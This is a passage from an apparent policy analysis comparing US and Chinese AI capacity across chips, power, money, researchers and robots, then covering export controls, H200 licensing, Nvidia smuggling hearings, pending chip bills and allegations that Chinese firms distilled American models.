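Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Miller (2025), a historian of the chip industry, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that median estimates put China's capacity to make the most advanced chips at less than 5 percent of the West's in 2026 and 2027. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with a share near 4 percent, since a hundredfold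 increase would take Huawei well past Nvidia's present output.

China's main obstacle now is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the gap will narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's computing output, so Epoch thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's without foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 percent.

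The next problem is the processor itself. The best chip factories print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China cannot buy. Chinese factories instead print each layer in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip of that kind is not due until 2030. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though Chan thought commercial use was probably years away.

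China is spending heavily to change this. Alperovitch noted that it imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from $10.7 billion in 2016, and Chan said that Chinese factories aimed to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. Connecting many weaker chips into one large system can make up some of the difference. But Chinese chips also have worse software. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, their programming tools are buggy and poorly documented, and Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

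The US leads in chip design and ownership much more than in manufacturing. Clark told the Select Committee that the US share of world semiconductor production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. A later figure, for 2024, is 19 percent measured by value added. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so a war over Taiwan would hurt American AI badly, though Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

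### Electricity

Clark warned the Select Committee that the United States risked "ceding ground to China" on energy. He cited Anthropic's estimate that America needed 50 gigawatts of net new generating capacity by 2027. On the morning of the hearing, Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025) quoted him saying China was "building tons of nuclear plants".

Most of the power plants China is building are not nuclear. Chan told the committee ten months later that China had added over 540 gigawatts in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind. In four years it had added as much capacity as the entire American grid has. That comparison exaggerates how much electricity China gained, because solar and wind farms produce well below their capacity on average, but the remaining fifth of the 2025 additions alone comes to more than 100 gigawatts.

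Chan also cited the International Energy Agency, which expects American data centers to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double what they used in 2024. Spread evenly over a year, that is about 49 gigawatts, at least 24 of them added after 2024. Anthropic was asking for about twice that increase in less than half the time. Part of the difference is that power plants do not run at full capacity all year, but Anthropic was also assuming much faster growth. Anthropic buys a lot of computing power, so it would benefit if the government helped provide the electricity.

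The United States has enough money and fuel to generate more power, but it struggles to connect new plants and data centers to the grid quickly. Chan blamed slow permits, the long queue for connections, and shortages of transformers and high-voltage transmission equipment. Any of these can delay a data center even after its owner has bought the chips.

AI still uses a small part of the electricity a country generates, so total generation matters less to AI than it might seem. The world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. China has far more electricity than its AI chips could use, and most of the generating capacity it builds will supply factories, homes and vehicles.

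### Money

American companies spend much more on AI than Chinese ones. Chan told the committee that Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, which is more than Alibaba planned to spend in three years. Tom's Hardware later reported that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest a total of about $725 billion in 2026.

Chinese state money falls far short of making up the difference. Chan mentioned a new Chinese venture capital fund of $138 billion, which covers other technologies as well as AI. Even if Beijing spent all of it on AI in one year, it would spend less than a fifth of what the four American companies planned to invest. China also has a dedicated AI investment fund of about $8 billion. Local governments add subsidies, and investment figures may not include cheap electricity or free land, so China's total is uncertain.

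Chan and Alperovitch disagreed about whether money is holding China back. Chan listed limited capital among the main constraints on Chinese labs, especially startups. Alperovitch thought the constraint was chips, as DeepSeek's founder had said. They may have been describing different companies. Alibaba could probably raise more money if it could buy the chips it wanted, while a startup would struggle to pay for a frontier training run even if it could buy Nvidia's chips.

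Money also buys less computing power in China. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, estimated that Huawei's system was about half as cost-efficient as the systems American companies could buy, and that those companies were investing four to five times as much. Together these estimates imply that America adds eight to ten times as much compute as China. The method is rough, but the result is close to Epoch's ratio of seven to one.

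America's advantage in money may stop growing. Epoch notes that AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year and that accelerating it further would require dramatic economic changes. Investors could also lose patience if revenue is lower than expected. A Chinese government program might then keep spending while American companies cut back, though this has not happened so far.

### Research and people

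China may already be ahead on research spending. At a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on 30 June 2026, Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said that China had "overtaken the United States in total R&D spending" while the administration had canceled or frozen more than 7,800 research grants (quoted in Magnier (2026), *US must innovate faster to counter China's tech rise, lawmakers told*).

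Jedidah Isler, the chief science officer of the Federation of American Scientists, told the subcommittee about an analysis in which China led in research spending, active researchers, publications and patent applications (*Testimony of Jedidah Isler*, 2026). She also cited the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which ranked China first in research on 57 of 64 technologies for 2019 to 2023, and America first in the other seven. Two decades earlier, America had led in 60.

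These totals cover fields from medicine to materials, so they are weak evidence of who will build the best AI model. Businesses account for over 75 percent of American research and development, and the companies building frontier models pay for most of that work themselves. Rankings based on publications can also understate America's position in AI because, as Chan noted, its AI companies now publish less of their cutting-edge research. The cuts matter more for universities, which train researchers and study ideas that may not be useful for years.

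More cuts may follow. In May 2026 a House committee considered a bill to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 20 percent, to $7 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Democrats at another hearing said that the foundation had issued about 1,600 grants by 22 June, compared with over 3,000 by the same date in 2025. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Republicans called this misleading because total funding was similar to previous years. Both could be right if the foundation was making fewer but larger grants, which would mean that fewer research groups got money.

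Training replacements for lost researchers would take years. Isler testified that the median scientist or engineer earns a doctorate 6.8 years after entering graduate school, so a student who began this fall would finish in 2033. She said that in 2025 alone, 10,109 federal employees with doctorates in science and health fields left their jobs, 14 percent of all such employees. Many of them presumably did not work on AI. The effect on AI would be more direct if a few hundred of the people who train frontier models left.

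Immigration matters for the same reason. Isler said that 43 percent of doctorate-level scientists and engineers working in the United States came from abroad. She attributed a 2025 fall in international enrollment in graduate science and engineering programs to visa restrictions and a harsher policy environment. In a March 2026 survey she cited, 53 percent of researchers said they had advised students to consider opportunities outside the country. Witnesses and members gave similar warnings about immigration and research policy at the Select Committee's hearing in April (Quaggin, in *China willing to ‘buy’ or ‘steal’ US tech to get ahead*).

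Chan told the hearing that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. The figure came from a study of whether top Chinese AI researchers had stayed in the United States, so it seems to count people by where they came from rather than where they worked. Chinese researchers in California are part of America's advantage as long as they stay. If visa rules or suspicion drove them out of the country, China might gain many of them.

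### Robots and factories

At the June hearing, Jason Fiorillo, chief legal officer of the walking-robot maker Boston Dynamics, claimed, "To win the AI race, the United States must win the robotics race" (*Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*, 2026). He argued that leading in AI software would not be enough if American companies had to run it on Chinese machines, which might be open to tampering. Countries with better robots would also manufacture more efficiently, and faster manufacturing could speed up research.

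China clearly leads the United States in making and using robots. Chinese factories installed almost nine times as many robots as American factories in 2024, according to Standard Bots' *CEO Evan Beard To Congress*. The United States accounts for 5.4 percent of the world's robot exports and operates less than 10 percent of the world's industrial robots, according to ITIF's *America Needs a National Robotics Strategy* (2026). Chan reported that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

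Fiorillo's best evidence was the experience of his own company, Boston Dynamics. Its robot dog, Spot, dominated sales to university researchers from 2020 to 2022. Cheaper Chinese models then flooded that market because researchers found them good enough, although he considered them less reliable and less safe. He expected the same to happen in factories and police departments unless the government helped. Boston Dynamics would benefit from that help, but losing the research market is a real disadvantage because new software tends to appear first for the most popular robot.

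American companies still make some of the best software for robots. Chan named Google DeepMind and the startup Physical Intelligence as leaders in the AI models that control robots, and Waymo and Tesla as leaders in autonomous driving. But American companies have difficulty producing robots in large numbers, because most of the batteries, sensors and other parts are already made in China.

Robots are unlikely to determine whether the US or China has the best language model in 2027. They matter more if AGI has to do physical work, or if the contest is about putting AI to use.

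### Which shortage comes first?

America can lead in compute and still be short of electricity. A data center needs both chips and power, and whichever is scarcer limits it. American companies have chips they don't yet have the power to run, while Chinese companies have power but not enough good chips.

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses more electricity to compensate for weaker chips. It has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is around 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with roughly 1,500 for the world's AI chips as a whole, so Huawei's system needs about three times as much power for the same work.

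China could supply the power. America's 72 percent of the compute in Stanford's count comes to about 12 million H100-equivalents. Running that much compute on equipment like Horinger's would take about 26 gigawatts, less than 5 percent of the capacity China added in 2025. But China would need the equivalent of about 150 Horingers, and its factories cannot make the chips for them. Horinger has only 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. It is also probably smaller than the largest cluster of March 2025, which had over 200,000 chips, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

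The chip shortage already limits China, while electricity will limit America more as its data centers grow. America's AI chips needed roughly 8 gigawatts at the start of 2026. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year and efficiency did not improve, America's chips would need about 27 gigawatts at the start of 2027 and almost 90 at the start of 2028. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figures should be lower, but the grid could still slow the growth of American computing power in 2027 or 2028.

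China would need a long American slowdown to catch up. Even if American compute stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need almost three years to close a sevenfold gap. A power shortage would probably slow American growth rather than stop it, and companies could build some data centers abroad. According to the LessWrong post, China would have a serious chance of overtaking the US after 2030 if it had mastered EUV by then and American power shortages had got worse. That is plausible, but later than most of the AGI dates witnesses gave Congress.

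The timings in the table are rough estimates of how soon a change in each input would affect the best models.

| Input | Who leads | Direction | Effect on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | US, about seven to one | No clear change in national shares; China may gain slowly by 2031 | Within months |
| Chip production | US companies in design, Taiwan in manufacturing | China is producing more, but Nvidia's lead over Huawei may grow until 2028 | One to three years |
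| Electricity | China | China is pulling further ahead | Could slow US growth from 2027 or 2028 |
| Investment | US, by a wide margin | US spending is still rising fast, but cannot do so indefinitely | One to two years, the time it takes to build data centers |
| Research funding | China in total; US companies in frontier AI | Toward China | Five years or more |
| Researchers | No clear leader; the US relies heavily on immigrants | Toward China if the US admits or keeps fewer people | Months if leading researchers move, about seven years for new graduate students |
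| Robotics | China in production; US companies in some of the software | Toward China | Little before 2030, sooner for factories and armies |

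## Would limits on chip exports keep the lead?

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep China from getting advanced chips, the input it most lacks. Members of both parties now want to tighten those controls. Nvidia and several Trump administration officials have argued for selling China more, and federal policy matched their position for most of 2026.

### How the controls work

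The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Anyone who wants to send China a chip above a certain performance level needs a license. BIS can review applications case by case or start from a "presumption of denial", under which it usually rejects them. It can open or close a market by switching from one standard to the other, without changing the list of controlled chips.

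The main threshold is total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each score about 16,000. Designers can aim to stay under any threshold. The 2022 rules also depended on how quickly a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could sell China a fast chip with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, or computing power for a given area of chip, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply.

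The 2023 rules also barred exporters from sending advanced chips to a third country for a company headquartered in China, so a Chinese company could not have its Singapore subsidiary buy them. Commerce also keeps a blacklist, the Entity List, of companies that face extra license requirements. In September 2025 BIS extended it to any company at least half owned by companies on the list. About six weeks later, after trade talks with Beijing, BIS suspended the change until November 2026, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

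Controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for China to replace the chips it cannot buy. The United States cannot enforce these controls by itself, because some of the machines come only from Dutch and Japanese companies. Pottinger complained to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that those companies could still sell China some of the machines that print circuits, and could service equipment in Chinese factories in ways that American companies could not.

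Another gap was that a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent the same chips in a data center in Malaysia. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service, which its export rules did not cover, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) linked this gap to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips.

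BIS moved to close the gap in November 2026. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, or less than 1 percent of the capacity of Huawei's Horinger data center, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit also applies to linked data centers that share work, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, so a developer cannot avoid it by splitting a large training cluster among several buildings. The developer could apparently still rent smaller amounts from unconnected data centers, which would help little in training a large model but could be enough to run one.

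The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill giving it power over rented computing, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. It now says the 2023 rules prohibited the practice all along.

### How policy on the H200 changed

The Trump administration tightened the controls in April 2025 by blocking sales of the H20 chip without a license, but in July it promised to grant the licenses. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the restrictions had been "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". He had earlier denied any such bargaining.

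On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. US law bars taxes on exports. The government therefore planned to route the chips, which are mostly made in Taiwan, through the United States and collect its share as an import tariff, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify*.

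The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* took effect on 15 January 2026. It moved chips that scored below 21,000 and fell within a limit on memory speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Blackwell chips remained off limits. Exporters had to certify that their sales would not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers needed, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Shipments of each product to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

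In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, released licensing records that showed how BIS had applied the rule. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,000 of them, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

Very few H200 chips reached China. By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who oversees chip controls, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. By November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

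Democrats have also questioned the motive for the change. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, asked Jensen Huang about the $25 million Nvidia donated to Trump's White House ballroom a month before the H200 decision. Huang said the two were unrelated, KPBS reported.

### The case for tighter limits

The day before the H200 rule took effect, Pottinger told the committee that China's shortage of advanced chips was the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States. He accepted that China had brilliant engineers, plenty of data and heavily subsidized power plants. DeepSeek's founder had named the same shortage as his company's problem. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, had also cited it, saying in January that the main bottleneck was production capacity, including the equipment and software China needs to make its own chips.

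Pottinger used such comments to answer Huang, who had said in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, then said instead that it was "nanoseconds behind". Pottinger replied that a country so close would not have set aside nearly $70 billion for chip subsidies the following month. That is weak evidence, because a government might also spend heavily on an industry that is about to succeed. Huawei's product plans are better evidence. Chris McGuire, a former US official whom Pottinger cited, used them to calculate that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Jack Clark had also told the Select Committee that Chinese chipmakers were years behind. If they are right, China cannot soon replace the chips that America withholds.

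Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that other witnesses at the hearing also doubted that China was about to take the lead in AI, but did not see this as a reason to sell it chips. Cass, chief economist at the think tank American Compass, testified that denying adversaries advanced compute was a matter of national security. He then said he had copied the message word for word from the Trump administration.

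The other main argument is that chips sold to civilian companies will help the Chinese military. Pottinger listed uses including nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare and autonomous drones. The licensing records strengthened this argument, because the approved buyers included Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says have ties to China's military. Together they had permission to buy 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total. Being on the list does not prove that a company would use a particular chip for military work, and the H200 rule kept the existing bans on sales for military use. But American officials have little chance of checking what a chip is used for once it is in a Chinese data center.

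Huang has argued that the Chinese military would avoid American chips because it could not trust them. That may be true of chips inside a missile, but it is less convincing for research, where the military could use chips in a data center that a Chinese company controls. Under oath in December 2026, Huang called military uses of Nvidia's products a "blind spot" for him, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang asserted lack of knowledge about Megaspeed, chips*.

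In a statement published by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), Mast and Rick Crawford, the committee's chair, said in April 2026 that the export controls had already strengthened America's advantage. They had just come from a classified briefing with the CIA and other agencies, so the public cannot check the basis for their claim.

### The case for selling

Nvidia mainly argues that countries and companies will build on whichever technology they can buy. A spokesperson told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that America "cannot repeat 5G", the generation of mobile networks in which Huawei became a leading supplier, and that American AI technology could become the world's standard. Kessler gave a similar reason for the H200 decision in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Michael Kratsios defended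 the decision to another House committee on the day Pottinger testified, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

The mechanism is plausible. Programmers who use Nvidia chips write software for them, and that software makes the chips more useful to other customers. If a million Chinese programmers have to use Huawei chips instead, they will fix Huawei's software problems, and Huawei can then sell a better product in other countries. Sales to China would also give Nvidia more money for research.

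Huang has blamed the controls for making Huawei his company's main Chinese rival. Kyle Chan, who does not speak for a chip company, told Congress that the controls had pushed Beijing toward self-sufficiency. Some officials in Washington evidently shared this worry. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the H200 decision as a compromise meant to slow China's push for its own chips by selling it good ones, but not the best.

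Pottinger called the idea that China could become "addicted" to American chips a myth. He pointed out that Beijing had put an estimated $145 billion into its chip industry since 2014, so the effort began well before the 2022 export controls. He also quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said that imports would not weaken China's determination to develop its own technology and that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better".

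The two accounts can be reconciled. Before the controls, Beijing was already funding a domestic chip industry, but Chinese AI companies bought nearly all their chips from Nvidia. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who had had no reason to buy from them. If Nvidia could sell freely again, many of those customers would probably go back, unless Beijing stopped them.

Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that limits on chip exports would keep the US lead. Chinese officials considered limiting imports and requiring buyers to invest in domestic chips as well. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, notes that by January 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, who had supported the sales, was saying that China was rejecting the H200. Chinese companies were probably more eager to buy, since exporters would hardly have applied to ship 3.4 million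 chips without customers. But a plan to keep China dependent on American chips cannot work if the Chinese government rations them.

China's reluctance also weakens the case against selling, because chips that China refuses to buy cannot help its military. But Beijing could let its best AI developers buy H200s for training while making everyone else use Huawei chips. China would get the extra compute without the dependence on American chips that was supposed to justify the sales.

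The revenue argument is weaker now than when Nvidia first made it. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it is already planning its research without that money. But it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

A ban on chip exports creates demand for Chinese chips, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many of them Chinese factories can make. Whether the ban helps Huawei therefore depends largely on how much equipment China can still import. China's record equipment imports in 2025 are a better reason to worry about the policy than Huawei's rising market share.

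### What H200 sales would do to the compute ratio

The licensing records can be used to estimate roughly how much the sales helped China. According to the Stanford and Epoch figures, the United States starts with 12.3 million H100-equivalents and China with 1.7 million, a ratio of 7.2 to one.

An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so each approved chip counts as one H100-equivalent. This slightly understates the chips' value, since the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, and the MI325X has a higher peak speed. The calculation also assumes that every chip is delivered and used, that none would otherwise have gone to American customers, and that China doesn't buy fewer domestic chips as a result.

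If all 879,000 approved chips arrived at once, China would have about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, and the ratio would fall to 12.3 / 2.6, or about 4.8. If BIS had approved everything exporters asked for, the ratio would have fallen to 2.4. But deliveries would take time, and both countries would keep adding other chips, so the last column shows the ratio after a year in which everything else grows 3.3-fold, the recent worldwide rate.

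| H200-class chips delivered to China | US-China ratio if they arrive at once | How long ago the US had China's new total | US-China ratio after a year of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 20 months | 7.2 |
| 879,000 (approved) | 4.8 | 16 months | 6.2 |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 2.4 | 9 months | 4.5 |

The approved sales would have helped China considerably in early 2026, but growth elsewhere would have offset most of that gain within a year. The requested sales would have had a much larger effect. BIS probably could not have approved them all under its own rule, because the 50 percent cap would have required American customers to buy at least 6.8 million of the same chips, equal to more than half of all the AI compute in the country.

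The chips could also have made a large difference to a single company. Tencent's 150,000 approved chips would have had nearly twice the capacity of the Horinger data center. The ratio is valid only if controls on newer chips hold. A Blackwell counts for more than one H100-equivalent, so the same number of Blackwells would have narrowed the gap further.

These figures describe what BIS permitted. Very few chips had been delivered by July, and Nvidia's shipments have since stopped, so H200 sales probably had almost no effect on the ratio.

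### Smuggling and the questioning of Nvidia

Export controls protect the lead only if the chips do not reach China by other routes. In December 2025 the Justice Department charged two people with trafficking restricted Nvidia hardware. Nvidia said at the time that it did not see widespread smuggling.

A much larger case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of the chips ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, along with six other Southeast Asian companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

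The handling of that case has also become controversial. Commerce agents had reportedly been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance* (Hindustan Times) cites unnamed people who said Teter called Kessler about the investigation in late summer 2025, after Singapore police questioned Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. The article does not show that the call affected the investigation.

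Lawmakers connected Megaspeed to Jensen Huang personally because he had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the allegation. Jensen Huang testified that she had never lobbied him to oppose export controls or to seek approval for H200 or Blackwell sales.

Huang's account of smuggling has changed. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In a House interview on 1 December 2026, he acknowledged that AI processors had been smuggled into China and that by early 2026 he knew of evidence of diversion, according to a transcript reported by The Business Times. It is less clear how much he conceded about Nvidia's own chips. Press reports the next day said he had admitted that they had reached China,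 but Meeks said Huang had not specifically said so, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

Huang defended Nvidia by saying it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. That could be true even if many chips reached China. Other companies build the chips into computers, which go to data centers and cloud services, and Huang told the House committees there were "too many points of leakages" along the way. Dan Traficonte, an expert on US-China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that Megaspeed could have gotten away with diverting chips despite Nvidia's best efforts.

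Huang testified that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found nothing to support the smuggling claims. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision in 2025 to put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. Huang said he had found out about the decision afterwards and did not know the reason for it.

Teter was more forthcoming in his closed interview on 2 December. Mast said Teter "knew all the answers", but that they contradicted Huang's in several places. Meeks said Huang had named Teter as the person really in charge of export compliance, and that Teter then said he wasn't. Meeks concluded that Nvidia had no real person in charge, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). These are the lawmakers' descriptions of what Teter said.

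Nvidia says it has complied with every export control law, and Huang's prepared Senate testimony described a team that works to keep the company's technology from bad actors. Shortly before he testified, the company said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can show American auditors where their chips are. This should make it harder for a cloud company to move chips secretly, but it will not help with chips that smugglers have already taken.

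Smugglers would have to move hundreds of thousands of chips to change the national ratio as much as the H200 licenses could have. But a single developer could benefit from far fewer chips, and a smuggled Blackwell is more useful than a licensed H200. Huang told the House committees that he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train models on Blackwells.

### The chip bills

The Nvidia scandal gave several stalled bills new support. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, cited the decision as a reason for Congress to act on chip exports.

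On 3 December, shortly before Huang's Senate hearing, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include three bills in the final version of the annual defense bill. His was the last approval they needed, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Both chambers still have to pass the defense bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law.

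| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad | Passed House committee 42–2 in January; cleared for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Passed House committee in March; cleared for the defense bill |
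| MATCH Act | Seek matching limits on chipmaking equipment from allies, then apply American limits to foreign companies | Passed House committee in April; cleared for the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give Commerce clear power to license rented computing | Passed the House |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers first claim on advanced chips | Left out of the previous defense bill in December 2025 |

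The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed several times. The version that Mast's committee approved set two performance thresholds, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Exporters would need a license to sell chips above the lower threshold and could not sell chips above the higher one to China at all. Congress would have had 30 days to block certain licenses by passing a joint resolution. Since a president can veto a joint resolution, stopping a sale that the president wanted would normally take two-thirds of both chambers. Sacks objected even to this version, and endorsed a post saying that the bill would handicap Trump's dealings with China. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised text that circulated in November permanently banned the most advanced chips. The ban reported in December would last at least 18 months.

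That ban starts one generation above the H200, so it would not by itself undo the decision that Pottinger and others attacked in January. Sales of the H200 could resume under license if Nvidia, BIS and Beijing all wanted them to. In December 2025, Meeks introduced a bill that would also ban the H200, but the committee had not voted on that bill when it approved Mast's.

Nvidia's industry group had objected to the Chip Security Act, saying that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. That is harder to argue now that Nvidia requires some of its customers to use tracking software. The bill would extend tracking to advanced chips sent abroad generally.

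The MATCH Act could matter most in the long run, because it deals with China's ability to make its own chips. Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without the machines the bill covers, China "can't make their own chips". That is an exaggeration, since Huawei already sells hundreds of thousands of AI chips every six months, but access to the machines does limit how many good chips China can make. The bill also puts pressure on allies. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier draft would have banned companies like ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened the provision to require American permission instead.

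The Blackwell ban would change little at first, because Trump already says he opposes selling those chips to China. It would matter if he changed his mind during trade talks, as his administration did over the H20.

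## Is China catching up by copying American AI?

Tighter chip rules would not stop a Chinese company from copying American AI over the internet. Congress has heard about three ways to do this. A company can distill an American model, which means training its own model on the answers the American one gives through its public service. It can steal a model's weights or the developer's trade secrets. It can also legally read published research and download open-weight models.

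### What each kind of copying can transfer

Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that nobody can steal a whole model by distilling it. The answers a company collects from an American model do not contain the model's weights or reveal its internal design. The company still needs engineers, chips and a base model of its own, but distillation lets it speed up or skip some of the work.

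DeepSeek's paper on R1 gives an idea of how much a model can gain by learning from a stronger model's answers. Its researchers took a mid-sized open model from Alibaba and trained one copy by trial and error and another on R1's answers. The first solved 47 percent of problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, and the second solved 73 percent. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, which is legal. The researchers added that going beyond the best existing models might still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

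Distillation is harder than some testimony made it sound, because the copier still has to pay for a base model good enough to learn from the American model's answers. In June 2026 David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Select Committee that Chinese companies were taking the data in expensive American models and "dumbing it down", and could then avoid the investment that American companies had made (House Select Committee on China, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*, 2026).

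Stolen weights are worth far more, since they save the thief the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training cost, though the thief would not learn from them how to build the next model. Toner estimated that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Copying four terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about nine hours, so a company that monitors its outgoing traffic has some chance of noticing.

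For that, a competitor needs what Toner called algorithmic secrets, meaning private knowledge about how to design and train models. Such a secret may fit in one sentence of an internal message. Researchers also carry these secrets in their heads when they change employers, which monitoring internet traffic won't detect.

A lot of useful knowledge is public. Distillation comes from a paper that Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google published in 2015. American companies also build on Chinese work. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco startup that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing its latest product on an open model from Moonshot AI.

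### The evidence of distillation

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the Select Committee a memo accusing DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models. Google published a report on distillation the same day, and Anthropic published the most detailed one 11 days later. Mahmood told the committee in April that developers opened accounts under false pretenses to question the models in bulk. OpenAI said some also used its models to filter training data and to rate a new model's answers in place of human raters.

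Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In June, John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, cited news that Alibaba had targeted Anthropic too.

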